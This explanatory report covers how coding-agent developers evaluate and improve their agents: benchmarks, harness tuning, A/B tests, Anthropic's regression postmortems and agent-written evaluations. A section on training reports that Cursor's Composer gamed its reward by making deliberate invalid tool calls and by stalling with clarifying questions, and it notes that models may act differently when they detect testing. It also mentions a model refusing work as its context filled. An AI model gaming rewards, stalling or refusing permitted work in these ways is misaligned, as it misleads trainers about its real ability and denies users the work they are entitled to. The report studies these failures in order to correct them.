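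### From failed trials to fixes

Khan explains the early steps with a hypothetical baseline run in which an agent fails 50 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. A second agent reads the transcripts of the failed tasks and groups the failures by cause. One task failed because the agent never ran the tests, another because the agent's file-reading tool was broken. The groups show where one fix might help with several tasks.

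Suppose the team with 100 tasks sorts its 40 failures this way. In 14, the agent stopped without running the tests. In nine, the edit tool rejected an edit because the agent had misquoted the text it wanted to replace. In five, the container ran out of memory, and the other 12 have causes that occur only once or twice. The team learns little about the agent from the memory failures, so it should repair the containers first. After that, the rejected edits may deserve attention before the larger group of skipped tests. A rejected edit may have contained the right change, whereas an agent that skipped the tests might have been unable to fix the bugs even if it had run them.

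The second agent's diagnoses are only guesses, so a person should check a few transcripts from each group before writing a fix. Cline, in *Open-sourcing evals for open-weight agents*, prefers to leave the reading to agents. Anthropic built tools to help its staff read transcripts, and doesn't take a score at face value until a person has read some of the transcripts.

Grouping also works for token use. Cline noticed that its agent was using too many tokens with some models and at first treated this as a general problem. A comparison with agents that used fewer tokens showed that the excess came from a small set of tasks. In one run, 15 of the 89 tasks used about 55% of the tokens.

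After making a fix, Cline reruns only the affected tasks, then runs the full benchmark after those improve. This saves money, but it makes the fix look better than it is, because some failed tasks will pass on a second attempt anyway. When Cline ran the same build twice with the model MiniMax M3, 11 tasks went from failing to passing and 18 went from passing to failing. If a quarter of the team's failures would also pass on a rerun, two or three of the nine edit failures would pass without any fix. Rerunning the old version on the same nine tasks would show how much of the apparent gain is luck.

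### Cline's three zones

Khan divides improvements into three zones. The first is fixing obvious defects, such as a bug that crashes the harness or a provider that rejects requests because the agent sends too many.

The second is tuning the harness to a model, which Khan considers the most important. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, give examples from Cursor. OpenAI's models learned in training to edit files with patches, while Anthropic's learned to replace one piece of text with another. Both can use the other format, but they make more mistakes and use more tokens on reasoning, so Cursor gives each model the format it was trained on. Another model began refusing work as its context window filled up, objecting that the task seemed too big. Cursor reduced the refusals by changing the prompt.

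The third zone is overfitting, where developers make changes that raise the benchmark score without improving the agent for users, such as adding hints to the prompt that apply only to Terminal-Bench's tasks. Since tuning and overfitting both raise the score, a team needs held-out tasks to tell them apart. Cline stops when its score matches that of the best publicly available harness with the same model, and it usually ignores a gap of one to three points.

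Khan's account of Cline's work doesn't fit neatly into these zones. Cline first scored about 43% on Terminal-Bench, then gave the containers more memory and processing power, lengthened the time limits and adjusted how much the models reasoned. Khan doesn't say how much each change contributed. The extra computing resources and time changed the test conditions, so they would raise the score without giving users a better agent. More reasoning sometimes made the answers worse, and one model got stuck repeating "I am a model" for about 2,000 tokens.

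#### One change, four models

Tuning is harder when several models share a harness. To save tokens, Cline deleted the middle of very long tool outputs, leaving less than a sixth of each. The table shows Terminal-Bench scores before this change, with it, and with Cline's final set of changes.

| Model | Before | With the cut | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 32.6% | 41.6% | 46.1% |
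| GLM-5.1 | 48.3% | 52.8% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.2% | 47.2% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.3% | 43.8% | 41.6% |

Cline attributes a gain of 13.5 points for MiniMax M2.7 and a loss of 6.7 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to the cut. But those figures compare the first column with the last, so they include the effects of other changes. The cut alone coincided with a gain of 9.0 points for MiniMax and a loss of 4.5 for DeepSeek.

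The loss may also be noise. In three runs of one unchanged build, V4 Flash scored between 38.2% and 48.3%, a range that includes all three of its scores in the table. The gain for GLM-5.1 is more convincing because its scores differed by only about three points across three such runs. Cline says the DeepSeek models use the middle of long outputs while the other two get lost in it, which is plausible but can't be checked from these scores.

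A team that supports several models should still test a shared change on each of them. If the change helps some and hurts others, the team can look for a version that works for all of them or maintain separate settings. Cline mostly uses separate prompts for different model families and has to keep them all up to date.

### When intuition is enough

Many successful agents began without this kind of testing. Claude Code's developers at first relied on feedback from staff and users. Khan says that Cline's early approach was "vibes", and that the Codex team and others he spoke to took the same view. This was reasonable because the few standard benchmarks available didn't resemble their users' work. A developer can learn more about an agent by using it every day than from a poor benchmark.

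Intuition becomes less reliable when the remaining improvements are small, and when the developers' habits differ from their users'. Cline's agent worked well with Anthropic's models but less well with Gemini and some others. Khan says working on benchmark scores for those models helped Cline support them better, which made the product work better for people who preferred them.

People can also be wrong about large effects. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* describes a 2025 METR study in which experienced open-source developers worked on real issues with and without AI tools. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. A larger second round found no statistically significant effect on speed, so the slowdown may not apply to newer tools or other developers. Still, the developers in the first round misjudged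 the effect of AI on their own work, and anyone who judges a new version of an agent by how it feels could make the same mistake.

A team has waited too long to build evals if users are complaining that the agent has got worse and nobody can check. Anthropic says evals get harder to build over time because the team has to infer the success criteria from a live product.

Informal judgement remains useful after a team has evals. Descript, which makes video-editing software, first graded its agent's work by hand. It now uses model judges with criteria that the product team wrote, and people periodically check the verdicts. The criteria cover whether the agent avoided breaking things, did what the user asked and did it well. Khan wants both a good score and a good impression from using the product.

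### Cursor's experiments on users

An offline evaluation tests an agent on fixed tasks before release, while an online evaluation measures what happens when real users work with it. Cursor uses both to keep its view of model quality "aligned with what developers actually do".

CursorBench is the offline part. For the online part, Cursor runs A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the harness at the same time. Heule and Katz say that Cursor measures speed, token use and the number of tool calls, but that these don't show whether the agent did a good job. Cursor uses two other measures for that:

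- **Keep Rate** is the share of the agent's proposed code that is still in the user's project after a fixed time. It falls when users have to correct the code or ask the agent to redo it.
- **User satisfaction** comes from a language model that reads the user's replies. A request for the next feature suggests that the work was good, while a pasted error message suggests that it wasn't.

Both measures are imperfect. Bad code may survive because nobody has noticed the bug, and a user may delete good code because their plans changed. In a large A/B test, such cases should affect both versions of the agent about equally.

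Live results sometimes agree with other measurements. Cursor reports that semantic search, which finds code by meaning instead of exact wording, made its agent 12.5% more accurate. In live use, users also kept more of the agent's code and made fewer requests expressing dissatisfaction.

In another experiment, Cursor tried what had seemed a promising idea, using a more expensive model to summarise long conversations. The live test showed a negligible difference in quality, so Cursor shelved the idea. Heule and Katz don't say how the change scored offline, so its results on fixed tasks may not have differed from its results with users.

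Cursor's evaluation team noticed that scores on public benchmarks no longer matched how developers received new models, according to Anthropic's interview with Nate Schmidt, who maintains Cursor's evals. So Cursor built CursorBench around the vague requests that engineers make. In one task, the whole request is an error trace and the word "fix". Another tests whether the model questions a request that blames the wrong part of the program.

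Cursor has published a chart comparing CursorBench scores with an online measure, and argues that its benchmark matches users' experience better than public ones do. Outsiders can't verify this because the tasks and user data are private. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* points out that CursorBench tests how well a model works inside Cursor. That makes it a good guide for Cursor's own decisions but a weaker one for people who use another harness.

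### Comparing the ways to find a problem

Cursor also monitors the live product for errors. It treats any error of an unknown type as a bug in the harness, and an alert goes off when any tool's rate of these errors passes a fixed limit. Some other errors are normal, such as a model trying to open a file that doesn't exist. For those, the alert goes off when the rate rises well above the usual level for that tool and model. Once a week, an agent searches the logs for new problems and opens tickets for them. In one concentrated effort, Cursor cut unexpected tool errors by a factor of about ten.

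This kind of monitoring can't detect a wrong answer that causes no error. The table, which draws partly on Anthropic's guide, compares it with the other methods. The times are typical and vary with the product.

| Method | How soon it gives an answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evals | Minutes to a day, before release | Situations that the tasks leave out |
| Production monitoring | Minutes to hours after release | Bad work that causes no error |
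| A/B tests | Days or weeks after release | The reason for a difference, and small effects when there are few users |
| User reports | Hours to weeks after release | Mild faults, and the experience of users who say nothing |

A/B tests are often impractical for small companies. If users are satisfied with 70% of an agent's sessions, reliably detecting a rise to 72% takes about 8,100 sessions for each version. A product with 500 sessions a day would need about a month to test both. A small company usually has to rely on evals, error logs and conversations with users instead. It can still release a change to a few users first, which limits the damage from a serious fault even if there are too few sessions to detect a small one.

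### Regressions that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic has published accounts of two periods in which users complained about Claude's quality before the company's evaluations showed a problem.

#### August and September 2025

The first decline came from three bugs in the systems that run the models, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the models' output, and a compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

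In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, Willison quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". They missed it partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that makes a bad tool call and then corrects itself still passes a test of the final result, though the user waits longer and pays for more tokens. Counting failed calls and extra steps could reveal such a decline even when the pass rate stays the same.

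Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, more places to run them and better tools for investigating complaints. On the forum Hacker News, Mike Hearn criticised the apparent lack of unit tests and the plan to rely more on evals. He has a point about the compiler fault, because a direct test of the affected calculation would be cheaper and more precise than running an agent on hundreds of tasks.

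#### March and April 2026

Three changes to Claude Code caused the second decline, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes them. Each affected different users at different times, and at first the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. In the company's evals, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much faster responses on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the change. The evals had detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed.

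On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working with less and less of the record of why it had chosen its approach. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

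The third change was the instruction to be less wordy, which limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually to 100 in its final answer. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no regression on the evals it chose. After the complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and one bad result among several evals can be chance, but a drop for both models makes that less likely.

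InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, found evidence of the decline in her own records. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms she reported closely match the three causes. A company could track the same pattern across its users, subject to its privacy rules, and investigate sudden changes.

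Anthropic now runs a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It also plans to have more staff use the public version. Changes that might reduce quality will reach users gradually, after a waiting period.

#### Turning a complaint into a test

Each fault needs a different kind of test. To test for the deleted reasoning, a developer could start a session, move the clock forward by more than an hour and send several messages. An ordinary program could then check that the harness deletes the old reasoning once and keeps everything the model writes afterwards. This test doesn't need a model, so it can run after every code change.

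Testing the wordiness instruction takes many agent trials on difficult tasks, because a small drop in quality shows up only in the average. The effort setting needs a live experiment, since only users can show how long they are willing to wait for better work. A team that turned all three complaints into coding tasks would spend a lot on trials and still not know how long users will wait.

### Evaluations as training environments

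A team that trains its own model can also use its tasks as training environments, with the grader's score as the reward. Common training methods compare the scores of several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt passes or every attempt fails. The team therefore has to make the tasks harder as the model improves.

This requires far more tasks than people can write by hand. Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one method, an agent receives a working project with many tests and deletes a feature while keeping the rest working. The model being trained then has to rebuild the feature, and the project's tests determine its reward.

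Training tasks and closely related ones have to stay out of the test set, or a high score may reflect practice instead of ability. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on several independent benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but led on CursorBench when every model used its default settings. Test tasks leaking into training could explain the difference, but Cursor also trained the model for its own harness, and the rivals' default effort settings may not be their best.

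Real use can also supply the reward. Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions and produces a new version as often as every five hours, according to daily.dev's summary of a Cursor post. Users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But if a company trains a model to improve the same measures it uses to judge it, a better result is weaker evidence that the work improved. The company needs another check, such as a code review by people who don't know which version wrote the code.

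#### When the score becomes the goal

Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the reward, including behaviour the developers didn't want. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Cursor found two examples in its live training.

In the first case, Cursor had discarded every attempt that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. Suppose a success earns one point, a failure loses one, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A valid attempt then scores −0.6 points on average, while a discarded attempt scores zero. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

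In the second, part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This behavior is harder to correct because a question is sometimes the right response, and penalizing every question would teach the model to guess.

A separate test can miss these habits if the model recognises that it is being tested. Cursor's Federico Cassano has seen the same problem in training. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he stresses making the environments as realistic as possible. Live measurements are still necessary, because a model that behaves well in the test environment may not behave well in the product.

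### Letting coding agents write the evaluation

Building evaluations takes a lot of labour, so an obvious idea is to have a coding agent do it. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) call evaluation "the bottleneck in agent deployment" and test whether agents can build evaluations themselves. They gave Claude Code the source code and transcripts of 20 agents and asked it to write evaluation programs, making one general and one specific request for each agent, for a total of 40 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the program ran the first time and produced meaningful results, so a program that gave every transcript a zero would fail.

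Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the assistant succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts (30%) when it planned the evaluation before writing it, and in 35% without the planning step. It succeeded in 60% when it saw only the source code, but that figure is inflated because some of the evaluations it wrote tested stand-in data instead of what the agent had done.

The assistant also tended to measure the wrong things. For a trip-planning agent, it counted words from a list of 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" could score as well as a detailed plan for a visit. In another case, its 1,031-line plan called for experts to rate the answers from 1 to 5, but the program it wrote only searched for keywords. The plan-first assistant wrote an average of 1,902 lines of code per evaluation, including many files that the evaluation never used.

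Zhou and colleagues then built EvalAgent, which gives the same assistant written procedures for designing an evaluation, reusable code and templates, and a tool that looks up current documentation for software libraries. The success rate rose to 65%, with an average of only 289 lines of code. Three experts compared evaluations from EvalAgent and the plan-first assistant without knowing which system had produced each one, and they preferred EvalAgent's in 79.5% of comparisons.

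Without the tool for looking up documentation, EvalAgent's success rate fell to 20%, mainly because the programs used outdated model names. The experiment doesn't show that documentation alone would be enough, since the plain assistant could already search the web. With the tool, nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures came from one missing function in the code that connected to an evaluation library. Zhou and colleagues estimate that fixing this alone would raise the success rate to 87.5%.

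Only a couple of the 20 agents wrote software. Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old, so current models may need less help. A program that runs and produces varied scores can still give wrong verdicts, so a team should check it against human grades, as it would a model judge.

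## What a larger model, a better harness and a better evaluation each add

Models, harnesses and evaluations usually change together, which makes it hard to check whether evaluation limits coding agents more than model size does. A lab often updates its harness along with its model, and benchmark maintainers revise their tasks while the next model is in training. The most informative measurements come from changing one of the three while holding the other two fixed. Such measurements are easier to find for models and harnesses than for evaluation.

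### Newer models on the same evaluation

In Cognition's results for FrontierCode 1.1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.5% on the Main subset, which contains the 100 hardest tasks. Fable 5 scored 53.5%, Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 54.6%, which is 8.1 points higher than Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 may have scored lower than Fable 5 by chance, since a gap of two or three points on 100 tasks means little.

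Scores from version 1.0, released in June 2026, don't belong in this series. Lu and colleagues reported 34.3% for Opus 4.8 on that version. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the same figure and scores for two other models from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

| Model | Main, version 1.0 | Main, version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.3% | 53.5% | +7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 46.5% | +12.2 |
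| GPT-5.5 | 25.5% | 43.0% | +17.5 |

Opus 5.5's score is 20.3 points higher than Opus 4.8's first published score, two and a half times the gain when both models are scored on version 1.1. The revision also cut Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 from 20.8 points to 10.5.

At the end of June, Cognition (2026) warned that coming adjustments to the benchmark might slightly change the rankings. According to Epoch AI, version 1.1 gives a zero to runs that consulted sources containing the solution. That rule can only lower scores, so something else must have raised them, such as looser grading, revised tasks or different harnesses. The strongest model gained the least. It would have gained the most if the old graders had rejected a fixed share of every model's good solutions, so a general correction of overly strict grading doesn't explain the rise well. Because the cause remains uncertain, the scores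 are comparable only within a version. Epoch AI lists versions 1.1 and 2.0 separately.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose much faster. The best went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although OpenAI's audit later judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. Even if the later agent passed every broken task, it would have earned 50.3 points on sound ones, where the earlier agent can have earned at most 23.3. So if OpenAI's estimate is right, at least 27 of the 57 points gained came from sound tasks, though some of those may reflect fixes that the agent remembered or looked up.

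*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gives a cleaner, smaller comparison. CAIS ran every model in the same plain harness, Terminus-2, hid the projects' git history and blocked access to GitHub. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 56.7%. The standard error of such a difference on 731 shared tasks is roughly 1.8 points, so the 5.3-point gain is unlikely to be luck.

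### The same model in different harnesses

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks. The system prompts were nearly identical, and each trial had a 15-minute limit.

| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen / MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 / 37,000 |
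| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 / 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 / 1,547,000 |

The largest difference in pass rate between harnesses is eight points, with a 95% interval from zero to 18. The study's breakdown of failures lists slightly different numbers of solved tasks, which would make that difference ten points. With one trial on each of 50 tasks, this is weak evidence that harnesses hardly matter. The effect of the harness may also vary with the kind of work. On the eight tasks that required a fresh implementation, OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 69% of trials and the other two harnesses in 38%, a difference of only five trials in 16.

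The fortyfold difference in tokens is probably overstated. With Qwen, Goose's total is about 750 tokens per turn, and OpenCode's is about 26,000. The instructions and tool descriptions that a harness resends every turn would usually take more than 750 tokens by themselves, so Goose's total may leave out most of the repeated text. OpenCode's total includes stored text, which usually costs less. Vats and Golev say that accounting may explain part of the gap, but they consider the ratio robust because Goose does report a total. A team pays in dollars, so comparing bills would be more useful than comparing token counts.

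The harnesses also failed in different ways, with a similar pattern for both models. When Goose got stuck, it tended to stop without offering a solution. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted plausible but wrong solutions, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Two harnesses with the same pass rate can therefore require different amounts of checking from the user.

*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that changing the harness can affect a score about as much as upgrading to the next generation of model. It lists nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The model scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 62.9% in Terminus 2 and 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode.

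That range of almost 22 points is too large to be chance, but it doesn't measure the harness alone. Different teams submitted the entries and may have used different effort settings. They could also tune their harnesses to the benchmark, and a team whose harness did badly had little reason to submit. Gorinova and colleagues work at Tessl, which has built its own software for coordinating agents, so they have some interest in showing that such software matters.

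CAIS better supports the comparison with a model generation. To check its setup, it ran three OpenAI models in both Codex and Terminus-2, which offers only a command line.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain from Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

Changing the harness improved the full model almost as much as Anthropic improved Opus between versions 4.5 and 4.6, and it improved the smaller models more than twice as much. Similarly, in an experiment with another small model, a change of harness raised its score from 19% to 46%. But models might also benefit for reasons other than small size, because CAIS found its largest gap, about 25 points, for the older GPT-5.

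A stronger model can probably work with only a command line, while a weaker one makes more mistakes without the editing tools it was trained with. That would also help explain why Vats and Golev found so little difference between harnesses. All three of their harnesses were established coding agents, and they used nearly the same prompt in each, although the prompt is one of the main things that harness developers tune. Replacing an unsuitable harness can raise scores a lot, as when Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench, but switching between two good ones may add almost nothing.

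How well a harness works also depends on the model. Gorinova and colleagues cite work by Fan and colleagues in which the same harness was three to seven times as effective per token with some models as with others. A vendor's own harness isn't always the best fit for its model. In Terminus-2, Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher than Anthropic had reported, while Opus 4.5 roughly matched its reported score. In a Hacker News thread started by streamer45, a member of the FrontierCode team said that the version 1.0 scores came from the labs' own harnesses, but that each model sometimes did better in another one.

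A team can decide where to work next by running its current model in another well-regarded harness on the same tasks. If the score rises by ten points, the team's own harness is limiting the model, and paying for a more expensive model would only hide that problem.

The model can also change while its name stays the same. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 54.8% on the coding benchmark APEX-SWE after Anthropic re-released it, roughly ten points below its first result in June. Anthropic had added a filter for cybersecurity misuse that passed blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the filter also caught some harmless coding and debugging requests. A team that reran its evaluation the week of the re-release could have blamed the drop on its own latest change.

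### Separating size from training

A newer model can differ from its predecessor in training data, reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time, as well as in its number of parameters (the values set during training). Developers of closed models rarely publish that number, and price is a poor guide to it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 comes close to Fable 5 at half the price and greatly improves on Opus 4.8 for the same cost. Better training, cheaper operation or a different profit margin could explain this.

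The GPT-5.4 family is one of the closer public comparisons of model size, assuming that the mini and nano versions are smaller, as their names suggest. The full model leads nano by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 in Codex, which could be chance. Nano in Codex scores slightly higher than the full model in Terminus-2. So the apparent value of a larger model depends heavily on the harness. OpenAI may also have trained the three models differently, so size may not account for all of the 13.1 points.

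Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so comparing the two shows what further training adds when size stays fixed. The table also includes the older SWE-1.7, whose base model had a little more than a third as many parameters.

| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
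| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% |

After Cognition's training, a model that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning for coding scored between 4.5 and 5.8 points higher on these benchmarks. Part of the gain on FrontierCode may be due to the harness, because results on that benchmark come from several harnesses.

SWE-2 more likely inherited its weakness on FrontierCode 2.0's larger, stricter tasks from its base model, Kimi K3, than acquired it because Cognition had fitted it too closely to version 1.1. SWE-2's 26.1-point fall between the versions raised the suspicion of overfitting, but Kimi K3 fell by 26.5 points, and SWE-2's lead over it grew from 5.8 points to 6.2. That lead should have shrunk if the training had mainly taught SWE-2 the peculiarities of version 1.1.

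Kimi K3 is much larger than SWE-1.7 but leads it by only 2.2 points on FrontierCode, compared with 30.8 on DeepSWE. Cognition had built FrontierCode's principles into SWE-1.7's training. That training may have nearly made up for the smaller base model on the qualities Cognition chose to score while helping much less elsewhere, as the training claim predicts. But Kimi K3 was also newer and had its own extensive training, so the DeepSWE gap doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

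A larger model can even be cheaper to use. At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode 1.1 and cost 81% less per task, because it took an average of 53 steps instead of 127. It also began editing much earlier, typically at about step 18, whereas SWE-1.7 typically waited until about step 48. Cognition credits this partly to a reward that includes cost:

R = S − λC

Here S is 1 if the trial succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the cost of the trial, and λ sets how heavily cost counts at each effort level. With an illustrative λ of 0.05 per dollar, a success that costs $2 scores 0.9 and one that costs $8 scores 0.6. A grader that checked only success would give both the same score. The drop in steps is consistent with SWE-2 having learned from this reward to keep costs down. But the base model changed at the same time, and Cognition thinks a more capable model is better at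 judging which files matter.

Reasoning effort can change a score without any change to the model. On the 50 hardest tasks in FrontierCode 1.0, Fable 5's score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to about 31% at maximum effort, while GPT-5.5 stayed at about 5% or 6% at every setting. Cognition reports each model at its best setting, so its ranking does not account for cost. A team with a fixed budget might rank the models differently.

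### Measuring the base model by itself

Before a lab trains a model to act as an agent, it pretrains a base model to predict text. Researchers measure the errors in those predictions as a loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in a text the model hasn't seen, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each 60% would have a loss of 0.51. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it would be 2.0 for the first model and about 1.67 for the second, and lower is better for both measures.

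Measuring this loss doesn't require a harness, so it can show whether base models themselves are improving. A lower loss isn't necessarily due to a larger model, since more data and better training methods can also reduce it. It also doesn't show how much an agent built on the model would improve, because a model can get better at predicting the next word of a program without getting better at deciding which file to change.

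The loss is also unusually precise because it is averaged over a very large number of predictions, whereas an agent benchmark with 100 tasks gives only 100 results per run. A lab can therefore detect much smaller improvements in a base model than a product team can detect in its agent.

### How to measure what evaluation adds

A new evaluation doesn't immediately change any agent. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and SWE-2 grew from 3.3 points to 18.9 with FrontierCode 2.0, although the models had presumably not changed. The value of the new result depends on what people do with it and what they already knew. Cognition's own September results on Terminal-Bench 4 had put SWE-2 more than 30 points behind GPT-6 Astra. A team that read both benchmarks would already have had reason to doubt that the models were nearly equal, so it would have learned less from the new version than the change in FrontierCode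 scores suggests.

To measure an evaluation's contribution directly, researchers would need to run a randomized experiment. They would give every team the same agent, model and budget, and randomly choose which teams could use an evaluation suite. After a few months, people outside the teams would test every team's agent on new tasks. None of the measurements described here comes from such an experiment.

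Suppose evaluation adds three points to an agent's score, as in the earlier example of ten possible changes, and the teams' gains otherwise vary with a standard deviation of five points. At the same significance level and power as before, each group in the experiment would need 2 × 2.8² × 5²/3², or about 44 teams. Companies would also have to let half of the teams work without a tool that most people in the field consider useful.

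A company could run a smaller version of this experiment with, say, 40 changes that its developers once proposed for its agent. One group would decide which changes to keep after using the agent for a while, and a second group would decide from evaluation results. The company would then build both versions of the agent and compare them on tasks that neither group had seen. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 2,100 shared tasks, if the two versions had different results on 24% of them. This would show how much one evaluation helped one company, and if the evaluation's tasks were poor, it might not have helped at all.

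The lottery and the company's replay would test the information claim. Labs are better placed to test the training claim, because they can train the same base model twice. For SWE-2, Cognition used earlier versions of the model to find weaknesses in its graders, then made the graders harder to fool. But Cognition also tripled the number of training environments, changed the reward and added instruction-following requirements, so the final scores don't isolate the effect of the better graders. A second training run with the old graders and everything else unchanged would isolate it, but would be expensive at this scale.

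Gorinova and colleagues propose a cheaper practice for benchmarks, in which each submission includes at least one run that changes something other than the model against a fixed baseline. For example, a developer might report results for the same agent with and without its new search tool. A few hundred such pairs would show the value of harness changes much more clearly than a leaderboard on which everything varies at once. They wouldn't measure the value of evaluation itself, because every team submitting results would already have an evaluation.

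All of these experiments also need an outcome that the evaluation being tested didn't define. If one team tunes its agent on FrontierCode and researchers then compare the teams on FrontierCode, that team has an advantage whether or not its users are better off. Researchers could instead measure how often real maintainers accept the agents' pull requests. Gorinova and colleagues cite Li and colleagues, who studied 456,000 pull requests written by agents in 61,000 repositories and found acceptance rates between 35% and 64%. Those rates also depend on which tasks people give to agents and how busy the maintainers are, so the teams would have to work on similar projects.
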